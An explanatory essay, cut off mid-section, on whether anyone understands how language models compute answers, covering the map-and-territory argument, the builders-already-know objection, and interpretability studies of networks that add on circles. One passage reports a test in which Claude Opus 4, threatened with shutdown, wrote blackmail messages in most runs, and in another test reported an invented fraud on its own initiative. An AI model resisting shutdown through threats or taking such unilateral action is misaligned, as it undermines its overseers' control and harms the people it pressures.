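# What language models do inside: unexplained computation and how interpretability can test claims about it

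## What does it mean that a blank map is not a blank territory?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that make them can read every number stored inside, but nobody can fully describe how a large model gets from a question to its answer. Some people conclude that the model does little more than string likely words together, and others that something like a human mind must be at work.

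An argument from the philosophy of probability bears on both conclusions. In this argument, the map is a description of a thing, and the territory is the thing itself. A gap in the map reflects what the mapmaker doesn't know, and the territory there could be anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, wrote in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) that "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." This point is easy to accept and to overuse, and how much it proves about language models depends on how they work.

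### Running a model and training it

The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes new lists to the next layer. After the last layer, the program turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The whole process then repeats, several hundred times for a page of output.

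A language model uses two kinds of numbers. The parameters, or weights, are multipliers that stay the same for every prompt. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text.

IBM pictures the parameters of an older OpenAI model as 577 spreadsheets. The first has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 12,288 columns, or about 618 million numbers. The other 576 form 96 layers of six spreadsheets each. Each layer has four spreadsheets of 12,288 by 12,288 and two that are four times as large, or about 1.8 billion numbers. The total is roughly 175 billion, the size of GPT-3 from 2020. Newer models are much bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take almost 90,000 years to read aloud at one per second. Its model card lists 93 layers, with 104 billion parameters active at a time.

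No person picks these values. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, researchers don't know which values would be good, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word of existing text, trillions of times. Each prediction gets a penalty. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the usual penalty is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. A training algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, then moves the parameter a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. Technical notes by Glenn Lockwood put the training text of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current model, at 33 trillion tokens. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or grading programs prefer, but they change the parameters by the same kind of small automatic step.

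People choose the layout of the network, the data and the penalty, but the 2.8 trillion values that training produces come with no explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* uses a common phrase for this, "grown, not built". Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made the same comparison when he told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

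### Where the argument comes from

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer on language, made the map a standard comparison in the early 1930s. Farnam Street reproduces several of his points. A correct map shares some structure with the land, so if it shows Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, Dresden lies between them. But the map is not the territory, and it has to leave things out. A map at a scale of one mile to one mile would avoid the usual faults but would be useless. A printout of all of a language model's parameters is close to such a map.

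In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), the physicist E. T. Jaynes used the comparison to describe a reasoning error he called the "mind projection fallacy", which has two forms. In the first, people take the products of their own imagination for real properties of nature. Jaynes's example is the invention of gods. People who knew nothing of physical law but were well aware of their own will saw a storm and asked who was causing it, when they should have asked what was causing it. In the second form, people take their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, and claim that an event has no cause because they don't know the cause.

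One of Jaynes's illustrations of the second form uses the Poisson formula, which describes how many random, independent events, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, occur in a given time. Jaynes pointed out that one could write a hundred different computer programs, each following a complicated but completely deterministic rule, whose output would agree with the formula. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more of the same data, and might conclude that no rule exists. Anyone who studies a language model only by reading its answers is in a similar position.

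Jaynes aimed the second form at quantum theory, where the charge is contested. Readers who commented on *Probability is in the Mind* objected that some physical events may really be undetermined, in which case the uncertainty would lie in the territory. Experiments since then have also made it harder to explain quantum events by hidden causes of the simplest kind. This dispute doesn't extend to language models, because a model's computation is arithmetic on a digital computer. The same parameters, prompt and random draws give the same output, apart from small rounding differences. Similarly, a person who has not done the division may be unsure whether a large number is prime, but the answer is already determined. People who make the error about language models usually make a milder version of it. They see no procedure among the numbers and infer that there is no real procedure, though hardly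 anyone would claim that the model's answers have no cause.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, extended Jaynes's point from probability to mystery in general, writing that the phrase "mysterious phenomenon" wrongly makes mysteriousness a property of the phenomenon. Yudkowsky's *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007) applied this to vitalism, the theory that living matter moves and grows because of a special vital force. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Kelvin had filled a gap in what scientists knew with a substance, and Yudkowsky objects that this vital force explained nothing. A believer could not have predicted whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it, because the theory fitted either result. The force had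 no parts whose workings anyone could examine, and it left life as puzzling as before.

Yudkowsky's essay simplifies the history. It presents Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a product of living bodies, as a later blow to vitalism, but Wöhler made urea in 1828, and one of the Kelvin passages dates from 1852. Vitalism outlived the experiment by decades. Commenters also pointed out that Kelvin's "hitherto" left room for future science, and that a theory must have predicted something if a laboratory result could damage it. These are fair corrections to how the essay describes Kelvin and vitalism. They don't affect its logical point, because Kelvin's bafflement about muscles in 1852 had no bearing on what muscles were made of.

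The blank-map wording seems to have first appeared in the last paragraph of *Probability is in the Mind*, which LessWrong's "Rerunning the Sequences" series dates to 12 March 2008. The 2007 essay has the idea in other words ("ignorance exists in the map, not in the territory"), and the LessWrong Wiki's *Mind projection fallacy* has a variant about "a blank spot on your map". In the 2008 post's main example, someone tells you that a coin is biased but not which way, then flips it and covers it. You have reason to give heads a probability of one half, even though you know the coin is biased. A sharp-eyed robot might have predicted the same flip with 90% accuracy. You and the robot assign different probabilities to the same flip, so neither probability can be a property of the coin alone.

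Giovanni Battista Ramusio's map of northeastern North America, based on voyages of 1524, has a large empty area marked "Parte Incognita", the unknown part. Ramusio knew that people lived on the continent and drew some of them hunting and dancing. Yet, according to the Leventhal Map Center's *Parts unknown*, European claims to such land often rested on the legal principle of terra nullius, empty land, and ignorance could support "a convenient fiction of emptiness". Mapmakers of the same century also made the opposite mistake. They drew a huge southern continent reaching into temperate latitudes, where James Cook found open sea in the 1770s. Yudkowsky's line is therefore slightly too strong if taken literally. Some blank areas on a map do turn out to be blank, but you can't tell which ones from the map alone.

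### The argument applied to language models

1. Nobody can at present set out, in terms a person could follow, the procedure by which a large language model produces most of its answers.
2. That is a fact about what people know. It could change tomorrow, if somebody made a discovery, without any change to the model.
3. So the fact in step 1 does not by itself settle what the procedure is like. It might be simple or intricate, familiar or strange.
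4. Separately, the model does turn prompts into answers, and it does so by a definite series of arithmetical operations.
5. So the model computes something, whether or not anyone can describe it.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, whom kripken (2026) quotes, reject the first step because they hold that engineers already know the mechanism, having built it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz denied the step for a different reason in 2023, when it told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it was. The site has an interest in the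 matter because it promotes a book that warns against building superhuman AI, but the admission came from a member of the firm that had made the claim.

Only step 4 supports the positive conclusion. The line about maps, in steps 2 and 3, just removes a bad reason for doubting it. The line doesn't show that a model must contain something rich, though some people quote it as if it did. They usually want to make one of the stronger claims listed below, which are ordered from weakest to strongest.

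1. The model computes something.
2. The computation has a structure simpler than the full list of parameters.
3. People can describe that structure.
4. The computation amounts to understanding.

The argument establishes the first claim, but that claim is very weak. It is also true of a pocket calculator and of an untrained language model, whose parameters are random and whose output is gibberish, because both produce their output by definite arithmetic. Anyone who says that "nothing" happens inside a language model is wrong, but they probably mean that nothing interesting happens, and the first claim does not refute that.

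The second claim is true only if some shorter account of the network still predicts what it will do with useful accuracy. The website If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Quantum physics describes every atom in a differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears.

A language model's parameters are a short description of its behaviour, but the parameters themselves may have no short description. A model cannot store a separate answer for every prompt. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, a table covering prompts of twenty tokens would need 10^20 rows, which is more than half a billion rows for every parameter in GPT-3. The model must therefore work out its answers from something more compact, but that could be just the parameters. Even an untrained network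 is far smaller than a table of its outputs. Mathematics does not guarantee a shorter description of the parameters either. Fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of a given length have a description more than ten digits shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings.

Trained parameters are far from a random string, though, because the text that shaped them is full of regularities. There is also direct evidence of specific mechanisms in some places. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by the computations in its parameters and activations, have identified procedures for fetching relevant words from earlier in a sentence and for simple arithmetic. The same researchers have found models using different procedures for trivial variations of one task, and several separate groups of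 components doing the same job. When researchers switch off one part, others sometimes take over its function. A short account of the computation may therefore exist for one task but not for the next. Kelly argues more confidently in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the organisation of these systems is much richer than the phrase "pattern matching" implies, and that an account of their step-by-step procedures is already "partially in view". The word "partially" is important, because finding procedures for a few tasks does not show that the rest have equally simple ones.

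The third claim is partly about people, so here present ignorance does count as evidence. A structure could exist and still defeat every attempt to put it into words. The website If Anyone Builds It uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as its standard of success, because its engineers could have given the exact meaning of every number in it. Work on language models has produced only partial explanations. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce studied a question that models of the time got wrong, which was whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Its researchers had collected statistics on which texts most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained a second model to summarize these in English. When the small model answered 9.11, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and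 with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model gave the right answer. The phrase "it just predicts the next word" would have fitted the right and wrong answers equally well, much as the vital force fitted any outcome, whereas the researchers could use the account in terms of dates and verses to decide what to change. But that account gave them only rough labels for some positions, far short of the complete meaning of any one of them.

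Yudkowsky has turned doubt about the third claim into a prediction market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, where traders bet points on whether anyone will find inside a language model a pattern whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Earlier researchers had located where a model called GPT-J stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and had edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky does not count this, because programmers could write down such facts decades ago. The edited model could also give directions from Berlin to the tower's new location, and nobody had decoded how. Traders put the chance of success at 26% in May 2026. That estimate deserves only modest weight, since Yudkowsky alone decides the outcome and sets a deliberately high bar. Still, the question raises the possibility that people might describe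 all the parts of a model that resemble older programs and miss the parts that let it hold a conversation.

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends first on what the word means, and people who agree about every computation in a model could still disagree about that. One way forward is to choose a meaning that evidence could bear on. *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"* (2025) illustrates what is missing with a bag of small photographs, each showing part of one crystal. A person would try to assemble them into a single consistent image. On this view, a language model fits a few pieces together here and a few more there, but doesn't rearrange anything when the two patches conflict. This is an impression based on how models behave, and nobody has to accept it as the definition of understanding. But it is more useful than a bare assertion that models do or don't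 understand, because evidence could show it to be wrong. Researchers could look for these conflicts and check whether larger models produce fewer of them.

### What ignorance can support

The same reasoning rules out the opposite inference. "Even the people who built it don't know how it works, so it may well have a mind" draws a conclusion from ignorance, just as "nobody can show me any reasoning in there, so there isn't any" does. It is easy to make the first mistake and fill a gap in our knowledge with a person, as Jaynes's people did when they asked who caused the storm. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996) whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described God as being in one place at a time and doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent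 computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. They also pictured it as rather like a person, though less strongly than the others pictured God. The subjects did this despite their stated beliefs, and people are surely more likely to do it with a program that writes fluent English in the first person than with Uncomp.

Bayes's theorem can be used to work out how strongly our failure to explain a model supports one hypothesis about it over another. Let E be the fact that nobody has explained how the model works, and suppose the two hypotheses are that its procedure is intricate and that it is simple. To update the odds in favour of intricate, we multiply them by the probability of E if the procedure is intricate, divided by the probability of E if it is simple. Training leaves trillions of unlabelled numbers in either case, so even a simple procedure could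 be hard to find. If an intricate procedure would still be unexplained today with probability 0.99 and a simple one with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1.1 and E is almost no evidence either way. But if researchers would by now have found a simple procedure nine times out of ten, the second probability falls to 0.1, the ratio is about 10, and continued failure is evidence that the procedure is intricate. Which ratio is closer to the truth depends on how hard anyone has looked, and Jaynes wanted to ask physicists the same question when they reported that an event had no cause. Even a ratio of 10 would favour all intricate procedures alike, and most of them, like the processes that produce the weather, are not what anyone would call minds.

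## If engineers built the network, do they already know how it works?

The blank-map argument starts from the claim that nobody can set out the procedure by which a large language model produces most of its answers. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) deny this in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They think it is a blunder to extend "mysterianism", the idea that people can never understand the human mind, to networks, which engineers designed and built. They call the practice "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". If they are right, the argument has no unexplained computation to start from.

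### The case that the builders know

Guest and colleagues list three things people know about any network: its structure, what it is for, and the mathematical function that training asks it to approximate. The list is hard to dispute. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published microgpt, a program that trains and runs a small language model in about 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." Karpathy used it to train a model with 4,192 parameters on about 32,000 first names, and the model then produced new ones. Commercial models are much larger and have many refinements, but anyone who has worked through those 200 lines knows the basic method.

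There is also an argument from the parts. A network consists of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant and passes the total through a simple curve. With two inputs, a common version is

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Statisticians call this formula logistic regression and have long used it to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a disease from age and blood pressure. Nobody finds it mysterious. Guest and colleagues ask why a person who understands one unit should stop understanding when there are thousands.

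They do allow one gap in people's knowledge: the data that a network has stored in compressed form. They compare this to a digital library, where a reader may know exactly how the search software works but have no idea what is in the documents. In their view, the documents are the part worth studying. They also don't accept surprising behaviour as a sign of ignorance. Physicists understand a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum, even though nobody can forecast its motion for long.

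*The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) makes a related case about a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails from an engineer who planned to shut it down and seemed to be having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model wrote messages threatening blackmail, and journalists called the model a black box. Salvaggio argues that the model produced language to suit the scenario, as it would if someone had asked for a story. In another test, the prompt told the model to act boldly in the service of its values, and it reported a drug company for a fraud invented for the test.

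This explanation does predict that a different prompt will bring different behaviour, but it does little to explain the other 16% of runs. According to Anthropic, the prompt left the model two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. A story could plausibly have ended with either. Salvaggio also grants that nobody knows how the network processes all those numbers, which is the premise of the blank-map argument.

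Much of this repeats an older debate. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", arguing that it joins pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. In 2022 Murray Shanahan gave a careful version of the argument that models only predict the next token. He argued that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words most often follow those words in a huge body of text, and that "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer.

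Other writers inferred firm limits on deep networks from how they are trained. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith wrote in 2021 that these networks could not make the inferences needed to tell what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", or in the same sentence with "quick" instead of "slow". By 2023 ChatGPT could do both. This suggests that the description of how engineers train these models leaves out something relevant to what the models can do, though one failed forecast doesn't refute the description.

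### Three levels of explanation

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, sorted explanations into levels in a way that shows what is missing. His example is a supermarket cash register. An explanation at the top level covers what the machine computes and why. A bill must meet certain conditions: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, two piles of goods cost the same whether paid for together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition, regardless of how the register works inside.

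The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and the procedure, or algorithm, it follows. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits and carry when a column adds up to more than 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's circuits, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe.

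| Level | Cash register | Language model | Do the builders know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine computes, and why | Addition, because bills have to add up | The next token of existing text, and later the answers that graders prefer | They know the goal, but have to run the model to see what it does with a new prompt |
| By what procedure | Decimal digits and carrying | Whatever training has produced | Only in a few places |
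| In what hardware | Wheels or circuits | Chips that multiply and add | Yes |

Almost everything Guest and colleagues say people know belongs in the top and bottom rows. The two machines differ even in the top row. The conditions on a shop's bill determine the answer to every possible sum, but no amount of training text determines what a model will do with a prompt nobody has written before.

The parameters alone don't fill in the middle row. They give the builders a complete procedure, a list of multiplications and additions, but the middle level also includes representation, which means what the numbers inside the machine stand for. Marr points out that the choice of representation affects which operations are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and multiplication is simple in decimal but very awkward in Roman numerals. The designer of a cash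 register decided that one wheel would stand for tens and another for units. Nobody made such a decision about the numbers inside a language model, so a person can carry out every step on the list without knowing what the numbers stand for. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a car's differential, where someone can know the physics of every atom and still not see what the gears do.

### Two ways to add

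Knowing a machine's goal and hardware isn't enough to know what procedure it uses. For example, a machine that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 could store the answers to all 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums and look them up. Or it could store only the 100 sums of two single digits and add column by column, carrying when needed.

For 47 + 38, the table machine looks up row 47, column 38 and returns 85. The carrying machine adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so it also returns 85. The machines give the same answer for all 10,000 sums, so nobody can tell them apart from those answers alone.

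The table can't add 147 and 238 because it has no entry for them, and a table for all numbers up to 999 would need a million entries. The carrying machine only has to repeat its routine for one more column to get 385.

They also fail differently when a part breaks. Erasing one entry from the table makes only one of the 10,000 sums wrong. Disabling the carry from the units to the tens makes 47 + 38 come out as 75. The units digits add up to ten or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so 4,500 of the 10,000 sums are wrong, each by ten. If instead the stored value of 7 + 8 changes from 15 to 14, errors appear wherever the first number has a 7 and the second an 8 in the same column. That happens in the units column of 100 sums and in the tens column of 100 sums, with 77 + 88 in both groups, so 199 answers are wrong.

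Now suppose that training had produced one of these machines, using the usual penalty of −log p for each answer, where p is the probability that the machine gave to the correct one. Averaged over all the sums, the penalty is

L = −(1/10,000) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀,₀₀₀)

Both machines give every correct answer a probability of 1, so L is zero for both. The formula has no term for how a machine reached its answers. An engineer could therefore write the formula, choose the sums and watch the penalty fall to zero without learning whether the trained machine looks up the answers or works them out by carrying digits.

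The training goal isn't the only influence on which procedure a network learns. A network with too few parameters cannot store 10,000 separate answers, and the training algorithm may find some procedures more easily than others. Someone who knew enough about these influences could perhaps predict the procedure from how the network was built and trained, but nobody can currently do this reliably. Researchers have found small networks that learned the same kind of arithmetic in different ways.

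In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) suggest why training is so hard to understand. They treat it as a process in which the network's parameters change over time. A small difference in the random starting values can grow, just as a slight push can decide which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Each adjustment also depends on the results of earlier ones, and the training data influence the whole process. Engineers can record every step and still not understand the process. Since these properties are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

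That last step is tentative because different parameters don't always mean a different procedure. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the computation. Two training runs could produce networks with very different parameters but similar methods. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to examine the trained networks, because the training recipe was the same for both.

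### Why knowing one unit is not enough

We can answer the question about single units with school algebra. The unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and is on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. We want it to be on only when exactly one input is 1.

1. With both inputs at 0 the unit must be off, so b is not above zero.
2. With only one input at 1 it must be on, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero. Their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then above zero too.
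3. With both inputs at 1 it must be off, so w₁ + w₂ + b is not above zero. Adding b again cannot raise it, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b is not above zero either, which contradicts step 2.

No choice of weights lets a single unit do this, but three units can. One switches on if at least one input is 1, another switches on only if both are, and an output unit switches on when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. This network also adds two binary digits, with the output unit giving the digit to write down and the "both" unit giving the carry.

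The formula for one unit contains nothing about carrying, which comes from how the three units connect. A person can take in three units at a glance, but not billions. Mathematicians have also proved that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy, so the formula for a unit rules out very little about what the network computes. The theorem doesn't show which of these functions training will find, or what procedure the network will use to compute it. Marr illustrated the general point with a bottle of gas. Its temperature and pressure are consistent with the motion of its particles, but nobody works them out by writing an equation for each particle.

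The argument about data has the same problem. Somebody who knows all 10,000 sums by heart still can't tell whether a machine looks up each answer in a table or adds digit by digit and carries. The carrying machine has compressed the 10,000 answers into 100 answers and a rule, and explaining how requires describing its procedure. Programmers wrote the digital library's search software and kept it separate from the documents, but nobody wrote a network's facts or its methods for using them, which are mixed together in the same parameters.

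Guest and colleagues also hold that networks, as elaborate statistical models, can provide only correlations. This fairly describes the training data, since a list of sums and answers only pairs each sum with its answer. But although the table and the carrying rule both reproduce those pairs perfectly, only the rule also works for numbers outside the list.

Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" also leaves its mechanism unexplained. Given the text "47 + 38 =", a good predictor has to put 85 next, and both machines do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of argument the "Re-description Fallacy", because redescribing a model's work as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication cannot settle which mechanisms cause its behaviour. Similarly, an anatomist who knew only that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants could not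 have worked out how the eye focuses.

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges accepts that a language model is "glorified autocomplete" and a bundle of statistics, but compares this to saying that rivers are just water, which explains almost nothing about any particular river. Gyges overstates the point by calling later training only more autocomplete. That description fits a model learning to copy example answers, but it fits less well when a grading program rewards any correct answer, whatever its wording, because the model has no existing text to complete.

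### What the recipe is good for

The builders' knowledge is still useful. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that neither they nor anyone they know grasps how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, although they can inspect every number in it. Yet they consider the recipe, meaning the layout, the penalty and the learning rule, more useful to know. Someone who knows it can build variants for new tasks, while someone given a trained image network, with no idea of how such networks learn, could do little except run it on its existing task.

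They also explain why we might never reach the middle level. They think a meaningful understanding has to be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, and they believe that if a player learned any handful of rules, the rest would still matter a good deal. They expect human-like ability to be even harder to condense, because the world is full of particulars. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could derive this from a principle.

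This is probably the best support for the claim that what people don't understand is the data. Much of any language model may well be facts like those in the balloon example, which have no shorter description. But the same network could also contain compact procedures that combine those facts, and the balloon example doesn't rule them out.

Gyges considers the extreme case of the worry about length, a network with nothing wasted. No accurate explanation of such a network could be shorter than the network itself. Present networks have duplicated components, so they are not at that extreme, but a more efficient network might be harder to explain because less of it could be left out.

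In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, contrasts language models with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because someone programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or made a mistake. The app's programmers could remove tipping by deleting the code for it, but a model's builders usually can't change a behaviour this way because no specific lines of code produce it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore compares the field to the natural sciences, which also study things nobody designed. In August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still described interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

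Doctors have prescribed many drugs without knowing how they act on the body, so Amodei overstates the novelty of not understanding these networks when he calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Turing (1950) wanted his test of machine intelligence to allow a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. The idea that engineers could build a machine without understanding it therefore predates commercial language models and did not start as marketing for them.

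### Loose words and sales talk

The sceptics have a stronger point about the word "understand". Stein and Raidl note that philosophers have no agreed definition of it, and decline to pick one. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", according to If Anyone Builds It. Guest and colleagues say that experts do understand them. The two sides could agree about every line of code and every parameter and still disagree about whether experts understand the network. It is more useful to name an ability, such as predicting which of the 10,000 sums will fail after a particular part breaks. The builders of a cash register could do that, but the builders of a language model mostly cannot make the equivalent prediction.

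Understanding a network is also different from using it to understand something else. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a model's complexity or black-box nature is not what limits how much understanding scientists can get from it. This may well be true, but it is a claim about learning from a model, and doctors could learn about a disease from a network without knowing how the network works.

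As the pendulum shows, surprise is poor evidence of a missing explanation, since people can know a rule completely and still be unable to foresee its results. Writers who list the startling things that models do, and conclude that nobody understands them, are right about the conclusion but give a bad argument for it. The equations of motion are the explanation physicists wanted for a pendulum, but a language model's equations don't show whether it looks things up or works them out. That question would still be open if the model's behaviour never surprised anyone.

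Companies do gain from mystique. Salvaggio observes that a product its makers cannot control would normally count as shoddy, unless it inspires awe. But companies can also gain by denying the mystery. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, told governments that the black-box problem was solved and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, a claim that served its interests. About a dozen well-known people signed the statement. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that one of them, the programmer John Carmack, who runs an AI company, later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. Because companies can profit from either claim, their motives help little in judging which is true.

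Salvaggio argues that calling a system a black box can disguise ordinary secrecy. Early campaigners against black boxes wanted to know what data a bank's software used to decide on loans, and had little interest in the mathematics inside. People can ask the same kind of question about a language model's training data, its hidden instructions and the standards its makers use to grade its answers. The companies already know these things and could publish them without any advance in interpretability.

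## How can a computation that nobody wrote be found and tested?

Researchers have also taken apart real networks that add. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost everything that one such network does. The network is tiny by today's standards, but the method used to check the explanation can also be used on much larger models.

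The network adds modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 60 + 70 the answer is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but has only one layer. The first part of the layer, attention, copies information from one token to another, so that information about both numbers reaches the equals sign. The second part, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a block of 512 simple units, or neurons, that process the information at the equals sign.

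### Adding on a circle

An ordinary clock adds modulo 12. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The two angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. The remaining 60° corresponds to 2 o'clock, which is five hours after 9.

The network does much the same, except that it stores a position on the circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. To get the coordinates of the sum, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

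cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the clock, 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 2 would score 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 would score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, would score −1.

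With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. On each circle, a step from one number to the next covers a different multiple k of the basic angle, and the score of an answer c is roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The right answer scores 1 on every circle. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on one circle, but then it scores badly on others. For example, an answer that is 50 too high scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 52, but if all five circles count equally, its total is 0.11, compared with 5 for the right answer.

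Nanda and colleagues found this by looking for regular waves in the network's numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had any noticeable strength in the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Despite this close fit, the waves could have been a by-product of some other procedure, so the researchers changed the network to see whether it depended on them.

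The researchers replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from the formula. The average penalty on the network's answers rose by 3%, from an extremely low level, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the penalty much higher, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the penalty by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out had been making the answers slightly worse. When the researchers blocked the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

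A few lines of trigonometry thus almost completely describe a network with more than 200,000 parameters, though the formula fits the other 79 neurons less well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a small set of waves, shared by all the sums, can replace thousands of separate entries in the addition table.

At first, this network worked more like a table. In its first 1,400 passes through the training sums, it memorised their answers and did badly on sums it had not seen. For the next 8,000 passes, its results on both groups barely changed. But when the researchers tested it on the training sums with the five frequencies removed, its results got steadily worse over this period, because it was coming to rely on the circles instead of the memorised answers. Only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes did the memorised part fade and accuracy on the unseen sums rise to almost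 100%. The training algorithm constantly shrank all parameters, which favoured the circles because they could produce the answers with smaller parameters than memorisation needed. Without this shrinking, or something similar, the networks never got beyond memorising.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks may learn the same sums differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the kind with ordinary attention used the method above, which they named the Clock. The other kind had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. It also put the numbers on circles, but the researchers found that it then averaged the two points. They called this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the rim.

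For 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, the average of the two points lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 2 o'clock again. The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers average to the centre, where there is no angle to double. The pairs 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 both end up there, although their answers are 12 and 2. The two methods therefore give different scores:

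Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

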